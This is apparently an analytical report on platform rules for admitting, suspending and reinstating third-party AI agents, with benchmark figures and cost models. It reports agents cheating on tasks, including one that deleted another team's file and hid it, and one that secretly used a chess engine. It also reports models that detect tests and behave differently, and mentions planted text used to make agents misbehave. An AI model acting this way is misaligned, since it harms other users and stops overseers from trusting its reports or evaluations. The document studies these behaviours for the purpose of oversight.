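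*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating that has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Platform operators fear quite similar behaviour from third-party agents.

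The results for seven of the 20 models show how wide the range is.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A platform could reasonably treat the top and bottom of this table differently, since a low score is much harder to interpret than a high one. An agent built on a model that cheats in more than half of ordinary tasks should probably start with tight limits, because there is some evidence that cheating carries over to other behaviour. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the same concern about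 higher-stakes settings in its headline.

### Why a pass may not carry over

Cheating rates can vary widely between tasks. The 0.8% figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so it could reflect cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and none in the other 24. A retailer should ask for the results from the scenarios most like shopping.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) gives a more striking example. Hoang asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of its ability. This was probably an earlier version of Astra than the one Gray Swan tested. In all 20 games, Astra used a chess program that was available on the same computer, and it never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own reasoning, and Astra didn't use the program in any of five games. Five games is a small sample, and an agent that used the program 30% of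 the time would still avoid it in all five about 17% of the time. But the change is large enough to suggest that the first rule was unclear to the model, even if a person would have known to mention the program. Platforms that want to rely on rules for agents should write them as precisely as Hoang's second version.

The deployer's instructions also affect how an agent behaves, and a test of the bare model doesn't include them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the first, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but cheated in 37.1% of those passes, so they passed only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Strict warnings reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated under the harshest warning, and in four cases the warnings increased cheating. A deployer therefore has to test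 the agent with the warning in its prompt rather than assume that the warning works.

A good test result may also not apply to a new version of the model. Gray Swan published its reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart, and one model cheated more than twice as often as the other. If a deployer moved an agent from one to the other, a certificate that mentions only "Gemini 4" would still be true, even if the agent now cheated more often.

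An agent may recognise that it is being tested and give the expected answer instead of behaving as it would in daily use. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Odd responses from tools can give a test away, as can unrealistic data, such as a fake shop in which every customer is called "Test User". Apple's reviewers have a similar problem with dishonest developers, but an agent's deployer may be honest and unaware that the agent behaves differently during tests.

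Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but a model may still detect that it is being tested. Keeping the items private also makes it harder for a deployer with a bad score to check whether the scoring was fair.

The scoring may be wrong. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and instead plants opportunities to cheat that software can detect automatically. A shop could do the same by leaving another customer's discount code where a test agent will find it. If the agent uses the code, nobody has to judge its intent. But the method only detects cheating that uses the planted opportunities.

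Tests of resistance to attack need a different reading again, because an attacker can try many times. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, 0.3% of attempts to break the most resistant model succeeded. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The evidence that helps a platform most can also reveal a lot about people who have done nothing wrong.

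| Evidence | Main cost | Whom it exposes | How to limit the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Staff time to read it | Users and the people they write to | Disclose only the disputed session |
| Chip attestation | Suitable hardware, and approval of each version | The deployer, slightly | Share the hash and keep the code private |
| Audit certificate | The auditor's fee, again after each major change | The deployer, to the auditor | Publish the conclusions and keep the working private |
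| Confirmed preconditions | Delay, and a connection to each source | The user, to each source | Let each source answer only yes or no |
| Test | Building realistic trials and checking results | Almost nobody, if the customers are invented | Avoid copying real accounts |

Logs are cheap to store. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each entry is two kilobytes, a year's log takes up about 146 megabytes, less than many phone videos. But reading logs can be very expensive. METR used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models in six days, and few disputes could justify spending even a small fraction of that.

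The user's instruction is the most sensitive field in a log and often the most informative. Someone might ask an agent to find a divorce lawyer and then order a birthday present. If the shop received the whole log after a dispute about the present, it would learn about the divorce. A deployer should keep the full log and hand over only the entries about the disputed order. Hashes let the shop check that those entries belong to the original log without reading the others.

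Hashes can still leak a little information. If an entry can only be "approved" or "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. It also lets the deployer honour a user's deletion request by erasing the text and the random number and keeping only the hash. The chain stays intact, and nobody can recover what the user wrote.

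Commercial rivals have a further reason to be careful about sharing evidence. Amazon could fairly ask Meta for evidence of what Muse did on its site, but a full log might show what the same customers bought elsewhere, and Meta's instructions to the model could help Amazon improve its own agents. A neutral reviewer who reads everything and reports only the conclusion would suit both companies better than a direct exchange. The OpenAI investigation worked roughly this way, but it also showed that outsiders then have to trust a reviewer whose evidence they can't see.

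Small deployers have fewer secrets to protect and less money. A $20,000 audit costs two cents per user for an agent with a million users, but it would be far too expensive for someone running OpenClaw at home. It makes more sense to audit the shared software once. OpenClaw's makers could obtain a certificate for a particular version, and people running it unchanged could show a matching hash. This works only until the user installs a skill, which most will want to do. For agents the certificate doesn't cover, a platform can accept weaker evidence and set lower limits, since a spending cap of, say, $50 restricts how quickly an agent can do damage.

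The evidence a platform can demand depends on its relationship with the deployer. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A store or registry belongs to the second group and can require logs and certificates for entry. A retail site that receives an unannounced agent through a customer's account is much closer to an open environment. It may have no contract with the deployer and no way to contact it, so it can count only on its own logs.

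## A procedure for admitting, suspending and reinstating agents

A platform that has collected evidence about an agent still needs rules for acting on that evidence. None of the cases has a complete set of rules, but most have at least one part worth copying.

| Case | Check before entry | Who can stop the agent | Notice | Who hears the appeal | What earns reinstatement | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
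| Apple's App Store | Review of each version | Apple | Rule, but often no app or date in terminations | Apple's review board | A fix or an accepted plan | Yearly totals |
| Social networks in the EU | Usually none | The network | Detailed reasons, by law | The network, then an outside body | A successful complaint | Totals and a database |
| ClawHub | Automated scans, possibly after listing | ClawHub, sometimes automatically | Finding, version and date | ClawHub, with no deadline | A corrected version or a confirmed false alarm | Scan results |
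| Google's Antigravity | A customer sign-in | Google | "Violation", with no tool or date | Support staff, who often couldn't help | A ticked box, later a bulk restoration | No count of suspensions |
| Amazon | Amazon's permission | Amazon | Letter to the developer, pop-up for the customer | In practice, the courts | Unclear | Conditions of use |
| Wikipedia | Public request and usually a trial | Any editor if there is a stop button, or an administrator | Public discussion | Other editors | A fix or new conditions | Nearly everything |
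| EU stock exchanges | Firm's controls and basic tests | The exchange, also at the firm's request | Varies | Varies | Varies | Suspension policy |

The admission rules proposed here are based mostly on existing practice, but no platform in the table is known to have tried the proposed suspension threshold or the re-test before reinstatement. Zhang and Xu have published the closest alternative. They would allow time-limited emergency suspensions backed by logged technical reasons, followed by notice, a chance to fix the problem, an appeal and recertification. They note that these details don't follow from their economic model, and don't say how likely a harm must be before a platform acts.

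### Admission: more evidence for higher stakes

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by whether anyone can reverse, pause or compensate for their effects, and requiring more evidence and independent review for actions whose effects are harder to repair. Three tiers of actions are probably enough for most platforms.

| Tier | Example | Evidence before entry | Limits after entry |
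|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages | Comparing prices | A signed request that identifies the deployer | Traffic limit |
| Acting in an account, with reversible effects | Filling a basket | Delegated access, a log and a short trial | The permissions the user granted |
| Payments and other irreversible acts | Buying a non-refundable ticket | All of the above, tests of this version on this task, and a deployer able to cover losses | Spending cap, and confirmation of the riskiest acts |

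Wikipedia is a precedent for the first two tiers, since it lets software read pages without approval but usually requires a trial before a bot edits them. The caps in the third tier come from stock exchanges. Making deployers cover losses is a proposal, and Zhang and Xu suggest doing it through insurance or a bond.

An action's tier should depend on its consequences, not on whether the site has an undo button. Messaging a stranger belongs in the third tier because the stranger may read the message before the network can delete it. A hotel booking with free cancellation can stay in the second tier until the cancellation deadline.

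An agent shouldn't move up a tier just because it has behaved well a few times. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, because such a record can't rule out a true failure rate of 25.9%. Their software sorts actions into 33 classes, 13 of which need approval however good the agent's record is. A shop could keep a similar list of actions that always need approval, such as changing a password or adding a new payment card.

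### When the evidence justifies a suspension

Suppose a retailer's monitoring suggests that a shopping agent is placing orders that its users didn't ask for. Let p be the probability that the agent is harmful, W the daily cost of a wrongful suspension, and H the daily cost of leaving a harmful agent running. Suspending the agent costs (1 − p)W on average and leaving it alone costs pH, so suspension is cheaper when

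pH > (1 − p)W, or equivalently p > W/(W + H).

If W is $2,000 and H is $48,000, the threshold is 2,000/50,000, or 4%. At 4%, either choice costs an average of $1,920 a day. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) weighs the costs the same way for the decision to release an AI model.

W has to include the losses of users and the deployer, which a platform will be tempted to ignore. A retailer that counted only its own $200 in lost commission would set the threshold at 0.4% and suspend agents on very weak evidence. If the retailer has a competing agent, it might even regard the suspension as a gain. Somebody other than the platform should therefore be able to question its estimate of W.

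A low threshold also means that most suspended agents may be harmless. If 100 agents each have a 10% chance of being harmful, the platform should suspend all of them, although about 90 have done nothing wrong. Suspending them all is defensible only if the platform reviews them quickly. Once a review could have identified the harmless agents, each further day they stay suspended costs their users and deployers $180,000 and prevents no harm.

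### Milder restrictions

Read-only access can lower W a lot. Suppose all the harm comes from orders, so read-only access stops it completely while preserving three-quarters of the agent's value to users. W then falls to $500 and the threshold to about 1%. Full suspension would prevent no further harm unless the agent also does damage by reading, for example by overloading the site.

A rate limit usually stops only part of the harm. In the next table, the limit costs a harmless agent's users $200 a day and cuts the damage from a harmful agent to $12,000.

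| Probability that the agent is harmful | Average daily cost of doing nothing | Of a rate limit | Of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $96 | $224 | $1,996 |
| 4% | $1,920 | $672 | $1,920 |
| 27% | $12,960 | $3,386 | $1,460 |

With these numbers, the rate limit is the cheapest choice between about 0.6% and 13%. The platform should do nothing below that range and suspend the agent above it. This fits a principle Pattison and colleagues borrow from law, that a restriction is justified only if nothing milder would achieve the same aim. They would accept evidence from safety tests as well as from actual incidents, so a platform could act before any theft occurred.

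*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, has a similar ladder of warnings, rate limits, suspension and finally a ban. It quarantines agents that fail because of software bugs instead of punishing them immediately. Eurex comes closest among the cases because its automatic restrictions end when the firm's orders fall back to the limit.

### Stopping an agent safely

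Cutting an agent off mid-task can do harm. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) discuss a robot that loses its authority while moving a patient from bed to wheelchair. They would have the robot first bring the patient to a safe position and then hand over to a person. Likewise, if a travel agent has booked a flight but not the hotel, the platform could refuse new tasks and give the user an hour to finish or cancel the trip. But if a hijacked agent is sending money to strangers, the platform should stop it at once.

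The suspension also has to cover any helper agents. Blycha and colleagues propose that revoking an agent's authority should cancel every credential derived from it, and that a log should record when each business learned of the revocation. The time matters because a business that deals with the agent in good faith and without knowing about the revocation may still be able to hold the deployer to the deal.

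An emergency suspension should expire after a fixed time, say 48 hours, unless a person has looked at the evidence and confirmed it. Google's users waited weeks, partly because nothing forced anyone to decide. If the platform can't meet the deadline, the agent could return under a rate limit while the review continues. The 48-hour limit is a proposal, and a platform with thousands of alarms a day would need more reviewers or better alarms to meet it.

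### What a deployer should show before reinstatement

If the review finds that the agent did nothing wrong, the platform should restore it immediately, without conditions or a mark on the deployer's record. If the agent did break a rule, the deployer should identify and fix the cause, pass a re-test and accept probation.

Waiting out a ban is poor evidence that an agent will behave better, because the same software comes back. In a simulated society of AI agents, *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) found that the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next offence was one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending, probably because its instructions told it to create conflict. A ban can still work by pressuring the deployer, who can change the instructions.

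The deployer should support its account of the cause with log entries from the incident. The fix may have to be a narrower permission. For instance, nobody can reliably make an agent immune to prompt injection, but an agent that sent goods to a stranger could be reinstated without permission to add addresses. Apple's improvement plans and the SEC's settlement with Knight Capital support this part of the procedure, since in each case somebody checked that the changes had been made.

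The re-test should include the failure that led to the suspension. Eide and Holt would make each confirmed failure a compulsory part of the next certification, so that a system can't pass on a new set of easier tasks. Their process for reinstating robots, which they haven't tested, starts with a person confirming every consequential action, followed by a supervised trial and an audit of the cause and the remedy. They point out that operators who expect any suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection instead of correcting the fault.

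*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects agents, adds two sensible rules. The network rechecks a suspended participant's identity and permissions before letting it resume, and doesn't automatically resubmit requests that it rejected during the suspension. Without the second rule, a traveller who had booked by phone instead might end up with two flights.

### How much a clean re-test proves

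If an agent fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

Showing that an agent's failure rate is below 1% takes 300 clean runs, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 (Kaur gives the exact figure as 2,995). At ten cents a run, 3,000 runs cost $300, which even a hobbyist could afford if software can check the results. If a person has to spend a minute checking each run, the same test takes 50 hours. If one run fails, the deployer needs about 4,750 runs in total, with no second failure, to support the 1-in-1,000 claim.

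The platform also has to count abandoned attempts. An agent that fails an average of once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-run test by luck. If its deployer can take the test 20 times without changing the agent, the chance of passing at least once is about 64%.

Many platforms will set a lower standard, such as completing at least 85% of tasks correctly. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials. Its observed pass rate is 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. Because that range extends below 85%, the right verdict is "inconclusive", and the platform should ask for more runs before readmitting or rejecting the agent.

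### Assumptions that agents break

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use and that the agent stays the same. All three assumptions are often false for agents.

Runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 120 shopping tasks run 25 times each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each task. Under a standard correction that Kaur describes, they are equivalent to only about 880 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290. The correction is approximate, but it shows why running 3,000 different tasks gives better evidence than repeating one task 3,000 times.

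A test can also be unrepresentative. If the re-test uses clear instructions but real customers write vague ones, its result does not bound the failure rate in real use. Attackers make this worse because they choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure. Changing the model can also make the result obsolete.

Agents may behave better when they recognise a test. Reid and colleagues suggest giving an agent the same task with different statements about whether anyone is watching. If it keeps to its spending limit when told it is being evaluated but ignores the limit when told that monitoring is off, the platform shouldn't rely on its runs without violations.

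Harm that takes several steps needs separate treatment. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) distinguishes agents that must start again from the first step after each failure from agents that keep their progress. Suppose a fraud requires four steps, each with a 20% chance of success. With 20 attempts at individual steps, an agent that starts again after every failure has about a 2% chance of completing the fraud, while one that keeps its progress has a 59% chance. A platform that tested only single, uninterrupted attempts could badly underestimate the risk from the second agent.

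Probation helps because it tests the agent with real customers and real pages. An agent that places 100 orders a day will reach 3,000 in a month. With a cap of $50 per order and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss over the month is at most about $150. But customers have to notice and report the bad orders, so the platform should ask a sample of them whether they got what they wanted. Eide and Holt would let software narrow a system's permissions but require a person to approve any expansion. It seems right to require a person's approval to end probation as well.

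### Notices and appeals

A notice should name the version, the action, the time and the rule. For example:

> At 10:02 UTC on 4 November, version 3.1 of your shopping agent placed 14 orders in one minute for customer account 881. Rule 6 allows five. We have blocked new orders, but the agent can still search. A reviewer will decide by 10:02 on 6 November.

ClawHub's notices show that a platform can provide most of this automatically. The platform should send the notice to the deployer if it can identify one, and to the user whose account the agent was using.

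*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier so that someone can challenge that action without obtaining the agent's whole record. It also recommends accepting complaints from people who never used the agent. For example, a small seller that loses money when an agent cancels a series of orders should be able to complain to the marketplace.

Someone outside the team that suspended the agent should review the appeal. Complaints about Apple's App Review support this separation. The outside bodies that review account bans in the EU have found that independent reviewers can do little without evidence. The platform should therefore preserve the relevant log entries when it suspends an agent and keep them for at least nine months, which covers the EU's usual time limits for complaints and outside review.

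If the platform can't produce those entries, the deployer should win the appeal. Restoring the agent on probation is safer than restoring full access by default, because the agent may be dangerous. The platform still has a reason to keep good records, since it can't maintain the suspension without them.

### Re-checking a random sample

The platform can estimate how often its suspensions are wrong by re-checking a random sample of them, as Meta does with posts. The new reviewers shouldn't know the outcome of any appeal.

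The sample should contain only suspensions that a reviewer has confirmed. Including emergency suspensions would make the error rate look much higher, because under the threshold rule many of them will involve harmless agents. The platform should report emergency suspensions separately, with the time it took to clear them.

Suppose the reviewers re-check 400 confirmed suspensions and find 40 of them wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 3 points. If the platform confirmed 8,000 suspensions that year, roughly 560 to 1,040 were wrong. Halving the margin would require re-checking about 1,600 cases. A registry with only 40 suspensions a year should re-check all of them.

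Measuring missed harms is harder because most agents the platform leaves alone are harmless. If 1% of them are harmful, a random sample of 400 would contain about four harmful agents. The platform could sample more heavily from agents that can spend money or have drawn complaints, then adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

The platform should also publish separate figures for agents it restored because it had made a mistake and agents it restored after a fix. Google's bulk restoration mixed the two.

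### Cost, gaming and large deployers

Most of the platform's extra work is reviewing emergency suspensions quickly. The annual sample takes less, since one person can review 400 cases at half an hour each in about five weeks. A small forum that can't do either could decline to admit agents to the third tier and still let them read and make reversible changes.

Publishing the rules will help some deployers evade them. Reid and colleagues want to hide the conditions that trigger automatic restrictions on a shared resource so that agents can't game them, whereas Zhang and Xu want published standards. A platform can do some of both by publishing what it forbids and keeping secret the signals it uses to detect disguised or coordinated accounts. A spending cap is almost as effective when published, provided that it limits total spending as well as each order. Otherwise, an agent could place a hundred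 orders just under the limit.

A competitor could also try to get an agent suspended by planting text on a page to make it misbehave, or by filing false reports about it. Eide and Holt warn that falsified monitoring signals can force unnecessary stops, and they propose confirming a single abnormal reading before it permanently lowers a system's rating. A platform could rate-limit the agent after one report and wait for a second, independent source before suspending it, unless the possible loss is very large.

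The most serious objection is that large companies can afford tests, insurance and audits that a newcomer can't. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that certification can keep newcomers out, and that platforms or established agent providers may capture it. They compare certification by the platform, by the government and by independent auditors under public oversight, and prefer the last when the platform competes with the agents it would judge. Replacing audits with lower spending limits only partly solves the problem, because a newcomer with a $50 cap can't serve customers who want to buy $400 flights.

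The threshold rule is no more lenient toward large deployers. For an agent with 100 times as many users, W and H are both roughly 100 times as large, so the threshold stays at 4%. A platform may still hesitate to suspend an agent that brings it a lot of sales, which is another reason to publish how many suspensions involved the largest deployers.

A bill in the US Senate would limit platforms' power to refuse agents. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports that the June 2026 draft of Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act covers platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. Warner introduced the bill in July, and according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would require covered platforms to let authorised third-party agents use their functions. A duty to admit agents would make fair suspension rules more important, because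 a platform that could no longer refuse a rival's agent could suspend it repeatedly to much the same effect.
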